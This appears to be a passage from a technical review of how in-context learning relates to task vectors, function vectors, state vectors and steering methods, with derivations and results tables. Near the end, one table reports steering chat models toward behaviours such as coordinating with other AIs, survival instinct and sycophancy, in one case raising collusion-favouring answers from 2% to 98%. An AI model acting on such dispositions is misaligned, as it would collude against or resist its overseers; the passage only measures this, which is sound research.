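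Brumley and colleagues compared function vectors and in-context vectors on Llama 2-Chat 7B. They tuned the strength and the number of examples only for the in-context vectors, yet function vectors did better on all four tasks with definite answers (antonyms, synonyms, capital letters and capital cities). When capitalizing a word, the model scored 29% without a vector and 97% with a function vector. With an in-context vector, it scored 26% using the original format for the example pairs and 67% after the researchers changed that format.

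In-context vectors did better at changing style. In one test, Brumley and colleagues tried to make the model respond to a negative review with positive text. The share of positive outputs was 24% without a vector, 15% with a function vector and 87% with an in-context vector. But this in-context vector also made the text much more repetitive, and the score excludes the least fluent outputs. Using pairs in the original format gave more fluent text but a somewhat weaker effect.

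The split probably arises because function vectors depend on a few heads carrying the task. The 20 strongest heads had a large combined effect on the capital cities task and a small one on removing toxic language. Part of the gap also came from the choice of layer, since adding the function vector at later middle layers, or at two layers, improved the results on style.

### Demonstrations shift attention by a weighted average

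Softmax attention gives a mathematical reason to expect that demonstrations shift activations. Let $s_i$ be the attention score of token $i$ and $v_i$ its value. Let $Z_D$ be the sum of $e^{s_i}$ over the demonstration tokens, and $Z_Q$ the same sum over the query's own tokens. A head's output is then

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in Q}e^{s_i}v_i+\sum_{i\in D}e^{s_i}v_i}{Z_Q+Z_D}=(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{query}}+\lambda\,a_{\text{demo}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{Z_D}{Z_Q+Z_D}.$$

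This is the weighted average that counted earlier against Dai and colleagues' linear approximation. As Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) show in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, one can rewrite it as the output without demonstrations plus a shift:

$$a_{\text{query}}+\lambda\,(a_{\text{demo}}-a_{\text{query}}).$$

The attention scores are dot products with the attention query $q$, so $\lambda$, $a_{\text{demo}}$ and $a_{\text{query}}$ all depend on $q$. Suppose two demonstration tokens have the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query's own token has the value (0, 0). For one query, the exponentiated scores are 3 and 1 for the demonstrations and 1 for the query's own token. The demonstrations get four fifths of the attention, and the shift is (0.6, 0.2). For another query, the same three values are 1, 2 and 2, and the shift is (0.2, 0.4). The second shift is smaller and points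 in a different direction, and their average, (0.4, 0.3), is not the correct shift for either query.

The identity is exact for one head in one run, but it doesn't fully describe how a run with demonstrations differs from one without them. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) points out that the demonstrations can also change the query's activations in earlier layers, so $a_{\text{query}}$ may differ from the head's output on a prompt without demonstrations.

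This indirect effect is large. *ICL-R* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, splits the change in each head's output into four parts. On average, information read directly from the demonstrations made up 25% of the parts' combined size. Changes in how the query's tokens attend to each other made up 29%, changes in those tokens' values 26%, and the interaction between these two changes 20%.

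The papers on task vectors and function vectors neither use the identity nor present their methods as motivated by it, though Jiang and colleagues write that the mathematical view of demonstrations as shifts motivated the search for a general shift vector. Hendel and colleagues cite the gradient-descent papers as related work. They note that the regression studies assume a known set of parameters for gradient descent to act on, and describe their own aim as finding such parameters in language models. Todd and colleagues cite the same literature only as background, and their method starts from the experiment with averaged activations. The method for in-context vectors only compares activations on paired texts, so it needs neither the identity nor gradient descent. A later method, *LIVE* (2024), starts from the attention formula and learns one vector and one weight for each layer.

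Jiang and colleagues object that such methods use a shift of the same size for every query. They instead give each head a learned vector whose size depends on the query. On questions about images, this beat prompting with 32 demonstrations by 3.5 percentage points in a nine-billion-parameter model. But they trained the vectors on 1,000 examples, partly to predict the correct answers, so the gain doesn't come only from imitating demonstrations more closely. Each vector's direction is still fixed, while in the identity it varies with the query.

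### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

A fixed vector can still work if later layers combine it with the query in the right way. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, found tasks where this mostly fails. They compared all three methods with prompts of eight demonstrations on four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. The results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent, include a method of their own, the task operator:

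| Task | No demonstrations | Eight demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | In-context vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0 | 68.8 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 0 | 67.2 |
| Uppercase | 0 | 100 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 0 | 100 |
| Reverse a sequence | 0 | 67.2 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 0 | 60.2 |
| Remove duplicates | 0 | 76.6 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 0 | 65.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.8 | 90.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 59.7 | 78.6 |

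On the other three models, neither task vectors nor function vectors scored more than 7% on reversing a sequence. The function vector's 57% on removing duplicates was also an exception, since its best result on another model was 16%. In-context vectors barely helped on the first four tasks with any model. Brumley and colleagues had more success with in-context vectors on similar tasks, perhaps because they adapted the format of the pairs.

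The task operator applies the weighted-average identity directly. For each head and position, Xiong and colleagues store the average of $1-\lambda$ and the average of $\lambda\,a_{\text{demo}}$ over several queries. For a new query without demonstrations, they multiply the head's output by the first average and add the second. The averages are fixed, but the change to the output depends on the query because of the multiplication.

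Xiong and colleagues conclude that both parts are necessary. Qwen3-4B scored 67% on translation and 100% on uppercase when they applied the operator only to the fixed words of the prompt template. It scored zero on both tasks with only the added part, even after they refitted that part to work alone. But an ordinary function vector, which is purely additive, scored 95% on uppercase in the same model, so the zero scores show only that this particular set of added vectors fails.

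The choice of tokens to apply the operator to also made a large difference. On sequence reversal, the operator scored 39% when applied to all positions and 8% when restricted to the template. Task vectors and function vectors are applied to only one token of the prompt, so they may fail on this task as much because of where they are applied as because they are the same for every query.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, explain the failures through gradient descent. They conjecture that a task vector acts like a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones. Call its input $\bar x$ and its answer $\bar y$. One gradient step from zero weights on this demonstration gives a matrix proportional to

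$$W=\bar y\,\bar x^\top,$$

which has rank one. A prompt with ten demonstrations gives a sum of ten such matrices, which can represent many more rules.

A rank-one matrix generally can't swap two vectors. Suppose $Wx=y$ and $Wy=x$. Every output of $W$ is a multiple of $\bar y$, so $y=cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x=Wy=cWx=c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. $W$ can therefore swap $x$ and $y$ only if $y=x$ or $y=-x$.

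Dong and colleagues tested this on LLaMA 7B with tasks that run in both directions. The task vector turned lowercase letters into capitals 91% of the time and capitals into lowercase 99% of the time. When the prompt mixed both directions, ordinary prompting stayed at 100%, but the task vector fell to 55%, and its errors were usually the right letter in the wrong case. In the mixed English–Italian task, ordinary prompting scored 70% and the task vector 47%. The task vector did better at copying letters, where it scored 98%, and at antonyms, where it scored 73% and prompting scored 83%. They match these exceptions to the two swaps that the algebra allows.

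The pattern fits the conjecture, but there is another explanation for the exceptions. "Give the opposite" is a single familiar task that works in both directions, while a model may treat "change the case" as two tasks and have no single vector for them. In addition, the algebra describes linear attention, whereas a vector inserted into a language model triggers nonlinear computation in later layers.

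In language models, a task vector also isn't equivalent to one ordinary demonstration. In LLaMA 13B, a task vector alone scored 85% on grammatical tasks, while one demonstration alone scored 56%. A demonstration that combines several others may, however, carry more information than a typical single one. Inserting a different task vector at every arrow of a prompt with four demonstrations raised the average score from 84.7% to 85.6%, and the score on two-way tasks from 70.4% to 72.5%. A gain is expected if each vector counts as another demonstration, but this one is small.

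### When task vectors form in training

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to see when task vectors appear. Inserting a task vector into a three-layer network trained on regression prompts gave an average squared error of about 0.25, which was better than random predictions (1.2) but worse than ordinary prompting.

Yang and colleagues found the vectors when each prompt began with a special token and had nothing between inputs and answers, but not when they put an arrow between each input and its answer, as Hendel and colleagues had done. They suggest that a language model has learned what an arrow means and uses it to summarize the task, whereas in their networks the arrow was only a placeholder. Dong and colleagues did find task vectors at arrows in small networks, but those networks used linear attention with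 constrained weights and explicit position markers.

In networks with more layers, the information about the task tended to spread out. Predictions made with a vector extracted from an eight-layer network were almost random, even though the same network learned well from demonstrations. So in-context learning doesn't require a task vector in one place, and failing to extract one doesn't show that a model hasn't learned the task.

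Dong and colleagues' theory offers a possible reason. In their linear transformers, task vectors didn't improve predictions from a complete prompt. They became useful when tokens were randomly deleted during training, because they served as backup copies of the demonstrations.

Yang and colleagues also got a network to form task vectors by adding a second loss. To compute it, they took an activation from a prompt with demonstrations, inserted it while the network processed a query alone, and measured the error on that query. With this loss, the eight-layer network did nearly as well with a vector as with demonstrations, as long as the vector came from a middle or late layer. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed about the same, and it performed better when the task changed partway through a prompt.

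A task vector is useful only if later layers can decode it. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that in a small transformer, the abilities to encode and decode a task emerged together during training. In language models, Yin and Steinhardt found that many of the heads that carry function vectors began as induction heads, and they never saw a head change in the opposite direction. They speculate that simple copying helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism that replaces it.

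### A stored task does not reveal how the model found it

Extracting a working vector shows that an activation contains enough information to select the task, but the skill may come from pre-training. For instance, the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" doesn't give the colour of corn. Most of the tasks in the original experiments, such as translation and naming capital cities, are also common in ordinary text. The vectors' success on these tasks fits task recognition at least as well as it fits gradient descent.

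*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) studied this distinction in small transformers trained on a fixed set of tasks, such as predicting the rolls of differently weighted dice. For tasks from the training set, activations were close to a weighted average of one vector per task, with weights that roughly matched each task's probability given the prompt. The network was therefore identifying which training task the prompt came from. For new tasks, it used directions nearly perpendicular to those vectors, and it could do this only when training had included enough different tasks. An extraction method that works well on training tasks may therefore miss what a network does with new ones.

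Gradient descent can also produce a compact vector. It does so in the nine-step construction of Akyürek and colleagues, but not in the one-layer construction of von Oswald and colleagues. The presence or absence of a single vector therefore doesn't establish whether a model is performing gradient descent.

Yang and colleagues' regression experiment is better evidence of learning, because each prompt had a new hidden rule and the extracted vector must have carried some information about it. But exact least squares, Newton's method and gradient descent can all reach nearly the same weights, so a vector taken after the network has finished looks much the same whichever method it used. To tell the methods apart, researchers would need to track how the vector changes as demonstrations are added. Li and colleagues came closer to this when they treated extracted activations as weights in training.

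## Optimizing an extracted vector as if it were trained weights

If demonstrations train a model during its forward pass, the activations they produce might behave like trained weights, and methods that improve trained weights might also improve those activations. Li and colleagues tried averaging and momentum, which both raised average accuracy, but three other standard optimizers reduced it to almost nothing.

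### The state vector

The argument begins with the linear approximation of Dai and colleagues, in which the attention output at the last arrow of the prompt is

$$a \approx (W_{\text{ZSL}}+\Delta W)\,q.$$

Li and colleagues equate $\Delta W$ with the change that gradient descent would make, and conclude that $a$ "can be regarded as parameters trained via gradient descent". This inference is loose, because the parameters in the formula are the matrix in brackets, and $a$ is only that matrix's output for one attention query. In the earlier one-weight example, this would be like treating the answer 6 as the weight 1.5.

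They then join the attention outputs of the first $L$ layers end to end and call the result the state vector:

$$V = a^1 \,\Vert\, a^2 \,\Vert\, \cdots \,\Vert\, a^L.$$

To use it, they run the model on a new query and, in each of these layers, replace the attention output at the last arrow with the stored one. The remaining layers run normally. They choose $L$ for each task on separate data. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy rose until about layer 14 and then fell, perhaps because later layers add information about the answer to the dummy query.

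Without further changes, the state vector has exactly the same effect as a task vector. The arrow has the same embedding in both runs, and the feed-forward networks take only the arrow's own activation as input, so once the attention outputs match, the activations also match up to layer $L$. Any advantage over task vectors must therefore come from averaging and momentum.

### Averaging and momentum

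A prompt with ten demonstrations and a dummy query has eleven arrows. Let $V_i$ be the state vector at the arrow that comes after $i$ complete demonstrations. The first method, which Li and colleagues call inner optimization, averages these vectors:

$$\bar V = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i.$$

In practice they average only the last seven, because the early arrows have too few demonstrations before them. The idea of averaging comes from model soups, a 2022 method that averages the weights of several fine-tuned models.

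The second method treats the difference between successive vectors as the effect of one demonstration, "akin to the gradient":

$$E_i = V_i - V_{i-1}, \qquad \hat V = \bar V + \text{opt}(E_2,\dots,E_N).$$

Here "opt" is an optimizer. With momentum in its usual form, it keeps a running total $m_i = \beta m_{i-1}+E_i$, and the last total is added to $\bar V$. $\beta$ was set to 0.5, so each difference counts half as much as the one after it.

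Even with linear attention, $E_i$ is more than the effect of a demonstration. Let $M_i$ be the whole matrix that multiplies the attention query $q_i$ at arrow $i$. In any one layer, the difference is

$$M_iq_i - M_{i-1}q_{i-1} = (M_i-M_{i-1})\,q_i + M_{i-1}(q_i-q_{i-1}).$$

The first term comes from the text between the two arrows. The second term has no counterpart in a gradient step. It arises because the arrows follow different input words and so have different attention queries.

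Writing out the momentum total for $\beta = 0.5$ gives

$$m_N = V_N - \big(\tfrac12V_{N-1}+\tfrac14V_{N-2}+\cdots\big),$$

which is the latest vector minus a weighted average of the earlier ones. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, 0, 4, 6 and 7, on their way to 8. Their average is 4.25, well behind the latest value. The differences are 4, 2 and 1, the momentum total is 3, and the final result is 7.25. Momentum has made up most of the ground that averaging lost. This is a sensible way to extend any trend, whether or not gradient descent produced it.

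In a preliminary experiment, applying momentum directly to task vectors produced no gain on average, which Li and colleagues attribute to the vectors' instability. The example suggests that overshooting may be another reason, since adding the same total of 3 to the latest number instead of the average gives 10, which is too high.

### Results on two models

The tests covered 12 tasks, with ten demonstrations and five random seeds, and were scored on the first token of the answer. Accuracies are percentages averaged over the six main tasks. In the "with demonstrations" columns, the prompt still contained the demonstrations, and the vector replaced the activations at the last arrow, except for the function vector, which was added to them.

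| Method | Llama-2-7B, zero-shot | Llama-2-7B, with demonstrations | GPT-J, zero-shot | GPT-J, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 0.3 | 72.5 | 3.0 | 55.8 |
| Function vector | 22.8 | 65.8 | 24.4 | 54.9 |
| Task vector | 53.7 | 71.8 | 35.6 | 54.7 |
| State vector, averaged | 63.9 | 73.0 | 41.5 | 56.4 |
| State vector, averaged, with momentum | 65.2 | 73.8 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

With no demonstrations in the prompt, the best state vector reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting with demonstrations on Llama-2-7B and 79% on GPT-J. The model also ran about three times as fast because its prompt was shorter. On three tasks with the larger Llama-2-13B, the task vector scored 49.1%. Averaging raised the score to 54.7% and momentum raised it to 57.4%, compared with 72.2% for ordinary prompting.

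Most of the gain on Llama-2-7B came from averaging. The zero-shot average over 12 tasks was 69.4% for the task vector, 76.0% with averaging and 76.3% with both averaging and momentum. Averaging helped on every task. Adding momentum helped on five, hurt on six and made no difference on one. Momentum helped GPT-J more, raising the 12-task average from 47.8% to 49.7%, but over half of that gain came from a single task, naming a person's occupation.

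The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When asked "What instrument did X play?" about various musicians, Llama-2-7B gave the expected answer 8.7% of the time without the state vector and 67.3% of the time with it. When asked for the meaning of "biography" with a French translation vector applied, it replied "It is biographie."

### Combining up to 100 examples

A hundred examples can be too many for one prompt, so Li and colleagues randomly divide them into groups. Each group produces one state vector, with one example providing the dummy query and the others used as demonstrations. The simplest way to combine these vectors is to average them.

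Their own method, divide-and-conquer aggregation, uses a second prompt in which each group's dummy query, now paired with its answer, serves as a demonstration. The prompt ends with a new dummy query. While the model processes it, the experimenters insert each group's vector at the arrow of the matching demonstration. The state vector at the final arrow can then combine information from every group.

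Both methods started below ordinary prompting and improved as the number of examples increased from 10 to 100. Plain averaging did better than divide-and-conquer with few examples but worse with many. Averaging has a natural interpretation in terms of gradients, because the gradient of the average loss over all the examples is the average of the gradients for equal-sized groups. Divide-and-conquer has no obvious equivalent in gradient descent. It compresses the examples twice, and it depends on the model being able to read a prompt whose arrows already carry information about the task.

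### Adagrad, RMSprop and Adam

If the differences $E_i$ behave like gradients, other optimizers should be able to use them too. Li and colleagues replaced momentum with Adagrad, RMSprop and Adam, three optimizers in wide use for training neural networks. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Zero-shot | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 0.2 | 71.0 |
| Task vector | 52.9 | 68.5 |
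| State vector with momentum | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| State vector with Adagrad | 11.7 | 16.1 |
| State vector with RMSprop | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| State vector with Adam | 6.7 | 10.6 |

These three optimizers did far worse than using no optimizer. Each started from the averaged state vector, which already scored over 60% zero-shot, and removed nearly all of that performance. With RMSprop, the resulting vector even stopped the model from using demonstrations still in the prompt.

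Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result "indicates a discrepancy between the state vector and updated parameters with gradient descent". They note that they lacked the computing power to search all the settings, and suggest that current first-order optimizers may not suit state vectors. But momentum is also a first-order method, so being first-order can't explain why the other optimizers failed when momentum worked.

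A more likely cause is how the three optimizers scale their steps. They divide each entry of the gradient by a measure of how large that entry has been, so all entries move by similar amounts. If one entry of the state vector changes by 1 with each demonstration and another by 0.01, momentum moves the first a hundred times as far as the second. Adam moves both about equally far, so a step size that is right for the first is a hundred times too large for the second. In ordinary training, the optimizer could correct this overshoot because it gets a new gradient after every step, but here the differences come from a single run and are not updated as the optimizer moves.

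Better settings might therefore have prevented the collapse, so the collapse doesn't refute the gradient-descent account of in-context learning. It is still evidence against treating these differences as gradients in any practical sense. The success of momentum is only weak evidence for treating them that way, since momentum only adds up the differences and keeps their proportions.

Adam-type optimizers can improve an inserted vector when they have real gradients. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) added a vector to the last token's activation in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and trained it with AdamW, a variant of Adam, to make the correct answers more probable. The trained vector's accuracy averaged 83.5% over seven datasets, compared with 37.8% for an extracted task vector and 37.3% for a function vector at the same layer. Prompting with eight demonstrations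 scored slightly under 80%.

The trained vector had the advantage of more labelled examples. For antonyms, it used 240 for training and another 160 to decide when to stop. It also may not carry the same information as a vector extracted from a prompt. A vector trained on the SNLI dataset scored 46% on RTE, a similar dataset with the same labels, and under 2% on the other five datasets. Much of its effect may therefore be to favour certain answer words. Even so, the experiment shows that AdamW can optimize a vector in activation space, so the failures above didn't happen simply because the vectors were activations.

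Yang, Cho and colleagues also compared their trained vectors with state vectors on SST-2, the film-review dataset, inserting each at one layer of Llama-2-7B at a time. The trained vectors did better at every layer, but the test puts state vectors at a disadvantage because they normally act on many layers at once.

### Averaging as noise reduction

Averaging should help even if in-context learning has nothing to do with gradient descent. Each state vector contains information about the task, but also about the particular input before its arrow. If the input information varies independently from one arrow to the next, with variance $\sigma^2$, averaging $n$ vectors reduces that variance to $\sigma^2/n$. For seven vectors, the standard deviation falls to 38% of the original. The real reduction is probably smaller, because the vectors come from one prompt and share most of their demonstrations.

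The results fit this explanation well. On Llama-2-7B, averaging helped most with naming the country of a landmark, the task where the task vector was least reliable. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 81.0%, and its standard deviation across seeds fell from 26.3 points to 1.7. In a separate test with 100 different dummy queries or sets of demonstrations, Li and colleagues found that accuracy depended more on the choice of dummy query than of demonstrations. They describe the dummy query as a source of noise and compare the benefit of averaging to that of model averaging.

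Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured this scatter in *From Compression to Expansion*. They collected activations from 100 prompts for each of several tasks with letters and lists, then calculated the ratio of the spread within a task to the distance between tasks. The ratio fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones, and task vectors worked best at the layer where it was lowest. Adding demonstrations lowered the ratio. The vectors for a task therefore gather around a common centre, and an average of several will usually be closer to that centre than any one of them.

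A plain average is also the same in any order, so its success can't show that the vectors form a sequence of training steps. When Li and colleagues plotted the vectors in two dimensions, those from the same position in the prompt formed clusters, and the clusters moved in a consistent direction as demonstrations were added. Gradient descent could produce such a path, but so could a model that grows more confident about which familiar task it is seeing. Because momentum depends on order, one could test whether the path matters by shuffling the vectors before computing the differences and checking whether momentum still helps.

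In their discussion of limitations, Li and colleagues write that the definition of state vectors "lacks a rigorous theoretical foundation".

### Other methods with the same motive

*Iterative Forward Tuning Boosts In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2023) had already based a method on Dai and colleagues' account. It objects that their account assumes a model processes the demonstrations only once, whereas people often go over examples several times. The method therefore runs the model over the demonstrations repeatedly and accumulates their effect in the attention keys and values. The model then answers queries without the demonstrations.

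In *Iterative Vectors*, Liu and Deng (2025) apply a similar idea to steering. They process the examples in batches, extract the changes they make to the model's activations, and refine these changes from batch to batch. They then add the result to the model's activations when it answers new queries. On four language models and a range of tasks, they report significant improvements over ordinary prompting, with less computation.

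Liu and Deng describe this as "simulating gradient updates", but the method uses no backpropagation, and its "meta-gradients" are changes in activations, not derivatives of a loss. Liu and Deng say the batches make the vectors more stable, which would also happen if the batches average out noise.

A different theory of in-context learning has led to a competitive method as well. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, start from the Bayesian view that a model uses demonstrations to infer a hidden task. They argue that a good vector should reproduce the probabilities the model gives when the demonstrations are in the prompt. Let $h_0(x)$ be the final activation for query $x$ without demonstrations, and $h_D(x)$ the one with them. They use ridge regression to find a matrix $W$ for which

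$$W h_0(x) \approx h_D(x)-h_0(x)$$

on a set of unlabelled queries. For a new query, they add $Wh_0(x)$ to the activation, so the added vector changes with the query.

This method improved average accuracy by 9.2% over existing methods, including state vectors, across eight classification benchmarks and five models. The regression minimizes the distance between two activations, whereas the gradient-descent account requires a loss that measures the model's errors on the demonstrations.

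## When adding a vector equals taking a gradient step

A gradient step on a bias acts like a steering vector. Most training also changes weight matrices, and a fixed vector can usually only approximate the effect of those changes.

### Bias steps and weight steps

Suppose a layer somewhere in a network computes $z = Wx + b$. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the inputs that reach it from $N$ training examples, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$ with respect to $z$. Subtracting a little of $g_i$ from the layer's output would lower the loss on that example. One gradient step changes the parameters by

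$$\Delta b = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i g_i, \qquad \Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i g_i\,x_i^\top,$$

so the output for a new query $x$ changes by

$$\Delta b + \Delta W x = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i g_i \;-\; \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i g_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

The bias term doesn't contain $x$, so it is a steering vector whose strength is the learning rate. The matrix term is again the dual form, which weights each example's vector in proportion to the dot product of its input with the query.

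The two-point example from earlier had the demonstrations (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1, zero starting weights and a learning rate of 1. A step on the bias alone sets $b$ to 0.5, the average label, and predicts 0.5 for every query:

| Query | Bias step | Weight step | Both | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

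At (0, 1), the bias step moves the answer from 0 to 0.5, away from the correct −1, while the weight step moves it to −0.5. More bias steps wouldn't help, because 0.5 is already the best constant for these two labels. In a deep network, too, training only the biases is equivalent to adding one fixed vector per layer, however long the training runs.

Fine-tuning usually changes more than biases. *Why Steering Works* sorts the common methods by which parameters they change. Ordinary fine-tuning of a layer changes both $W$ and $b$, while LoRA, a popular method that needs fewer computing resources, adds a trained low-rank matrix to $W$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. Steering is equivalent to changing only $b$, so a LoRA update is equivalent to a steering vector only if its effect is nearly the same for every input.

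### Averaging a weight step into a vector

The fixed vector that best approximates the effect of a weight step, in the least-squares sense, is the average shift the step produces across queries. Since $\Delta W$ is the same for every query, this average is $\Delta W\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the average query. If the queries average to zero, so does the shift. In the two-point example, the weight step changes the answers to the queries (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) by 1, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. The step halves the error on all four queries, but the changes average to zero, so the best fixed vector is zero.

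If the queries instead cluster around (3, 1), the shifts cluster around 2.5, so adding one fixed number to the output approximates the weight step fairly well. Whether a vector can replace a weight update therefore depends on both the update and how much the layer's inputs have in common.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn trained LoRA updates into steering vectors by this kind of averaging. They scale an update by a number $s$ and write $h(x,s)$ for the activation that results. For small $s$,

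$$h(x,s) \approx h(x,0) + s\,v(x), \qquad v(x) = \frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(x,0).$$

They then average $v(x)$ over a set of prompts. The approximation can be wrong because the activation may not change in proportion to $s$, and because $v(x)$ may vary from prompt to prompt. Kunda and colleagues prove bounds on both errors in terms of the network's second derivatives. In the two-point example, the output is linear in the weights, so all of the error comes from averaging.

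They trained LoRA updates for three styles of writing, each on a dataset of about 10,000 conversations. One update made a model answer with overcomplicated analogies, another made it use bullet points, and the third made it write in archaic, pompous language. A classifier then checked how often each style appeared when the researchers asked for it, alone or combined with the others. These are the average percentages for three models with roughly two to seven billion parameters:

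| Style | Updated weights | First-order vector | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 74.2 | 20.2 | 2.1 |
| Bullet points | 94.3 | 63.5 | 42.9 |
| Archaic language | 66.1 | 44.2 | 37.3 |

The vectors derived from weights did better than the difference of means but lost much of the effect of the weights themselves. The table probably overstates the loss, because the updated weights covered every layer and the vectors acted on only one. Kunda and colleagues also trained small corrections to the combined updates, partly to keep the two errors low. This raised the vectors' average from 42.6% to 46.4%, and most of the gain came from one model.

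### Simulating a gradient step with COLD-Steer

Unlike Kunda and colleagues, who need a finished LoRA update, Sharma and Trivedi need only a few examples of the desired behaviour. Their method, COLD-Steer, estimates how one gradient step on those examples would shift an activation, and adds that shift while the model runs.

Let $Z(x)$ be the activation for prompt $x$, $\theta$ the parameters that produce it, and $L_i$ the loss on example $i$. To first order in the learning rate, a gradient step on $\theta$ changes the activation by

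$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i \nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta L_i = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,g_i, \qquad K(x,x_i)=\nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta Z(x_i)^\top.$$

As before, $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. $K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a step on example $i$ moves the activation for $x$. For a single layer $Wx+b$, $K$ equals $x_i\cdot x+1$, where the 1 comes from the bias, and the formula gives the exact result derived above.

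In a language model, computing $K$ for every new prompt would require backpropagation each time, so Sharma and Trivedi use two shortcuts. The unit kernel sets $K$ to 1, which leaves

$$\Delta Z = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i g_i.$$

This vector is the same for every prompt, and adding it is exactly a gradient step on a bias at that layer. Sharma and Trivedi argue that the shortcut can work because, if models represent a concept as a consistent direction, examples of one behaviour should have similar gradients. That assumption fails in the two-point example, where the inputs are perpendicular, so a weight step on one has no effect on the other.

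The other shortcut uses finite differences. With $G$ as the sum of the examples' gradients and $\varepsilon$ as a very small number, they run the prompt through the model with its original weights and again with slightly altered ones, then rescale the difference:

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon N}\big[Z(x;\theta+\varepsilon G)-Z(x;\theta)\big].$$

This version keeps the dependence on the prompt, and it reproduces the weight step in the two-point example. However, $G$ can have as many entries as the model has parameters, and anyone who can store it and run the model with altered weights could also take the gradient step directly. This version is therefore more interesting as a test of the first-order formula than as a replacement for training.

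### What 50 examples can do

Sharma and Trivedi tested seven behaviours using multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which showed the desired behaviour. Each method had 50 examples, and each example paired a desired answer with an undesired one. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the percentage of desired answers was:

| Behaviour | No steering | Unit kernel | Difference of means | Finite differences |
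|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 28 | 28 | 52 | 90 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 62 | 62 | 82 | 86 |
| Hallucination | 70 | 70 | 86 | 96 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 76 | 78 | 76 | 60 |
| Refusal | 62 | 64 | 74 | 98 |
| Survival instinct | 58 | 58 | 54 | 72 |
| Sycophancy | 80 | 80 | 80 | 86 |

The unit kernel left five of the seven scores unchanged and raised the other two by 2 points. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it changed none of them, while finite differences raised the share of answers that favoured coordinating with other AIs from 2% to 98%. Using a fixed vector can't be the unit kernel's only problem, because a difference of means is also a fixed vector and clearly affected four behaviours. The unit kernel's vector may have been too short or pointed in a poor direction.

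The method worked better when the examples contained only desired answers, which required a different loss. In that setting, it raised three behaviours from 52–68% to around 90% on Llama-2-7B without chat training. So the choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of kernel.

The advantage of finite differences was smaller when the models wrote free text. On the chat model, the average score from an AI judge rose from 2.9 to 3.5 out of 10. On the version without chat training, the score stayed at about 4.5, while a difference of means reached 4.7.

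The ranking reversed on OpinionsQA, a dataset of survey questions that records how different demographic groups answered. Sharma and Trivedi used ten examples to steer the chat model's probabilities toward a group's answers, and measured the mismatch by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The average divergence over eight groups was 2.3 without steering, 2.2 with finite differences, 1.6 with a vector trained by ordinary optimization and 0.9 with the unit kernel. By another measure, total variation distance, finite differences made the match worse.

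In their appendix, they suggest that the loss on this task may be sensitive to changes smaller than the $\varepsilon$ they used, $10^{-6}$. But they also tried $10^{-9}$ and found no improvement. This counts against that explanation, although rounding errors matter more when $\varepsilon$ is that small. They call the cause an open question. The unit kernel's success here is evidence that a bias step can be effective, but not that it is effective to imitate a step on all the parameters.

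Both versions get their gradients from actual backpropagation. The experimenters choose a loss and run a backward pass for every example, which doesn't happen when a model processes a prompt. COLD-Steer is therefore evidence only about the link between added vectors and gradient steps.

One baseline put ten demonstrations in the prompt. The chat model then gave the desired answer 56% of the time on average, down from 62% with no demonstrations. Finite differences, which simulate a gradient step, raised the average to 84%. The comparison is uneven because 50 demonstrations didn't fit in the prompt, but it doesn't support treating prompting and the simulated gradient step as interchangeable.

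### The loss behind a difference of means

Sharma and Trivedi also state that a difference of means is equivalent to a unit-kernel step on a particular loss. If $Z_i^+$ and $Z_i^-$ are the activations for the desired and undesired answers in pair $i$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_i \lVert Z_i^+ - Z_i^-\rVert^2.$$

The gradient with respect to $Z_i^+$ is $-2(Z_i^+-Z_i^-)$, so a gradient step adds a multiple of the average difference. This holds only if the undesired activations $Z_i^-$ stay fixed. A real bias would shift both activations in a pair by the same vector. Their difference and the loss would not change, so the gradient with respect to that bias is zero.

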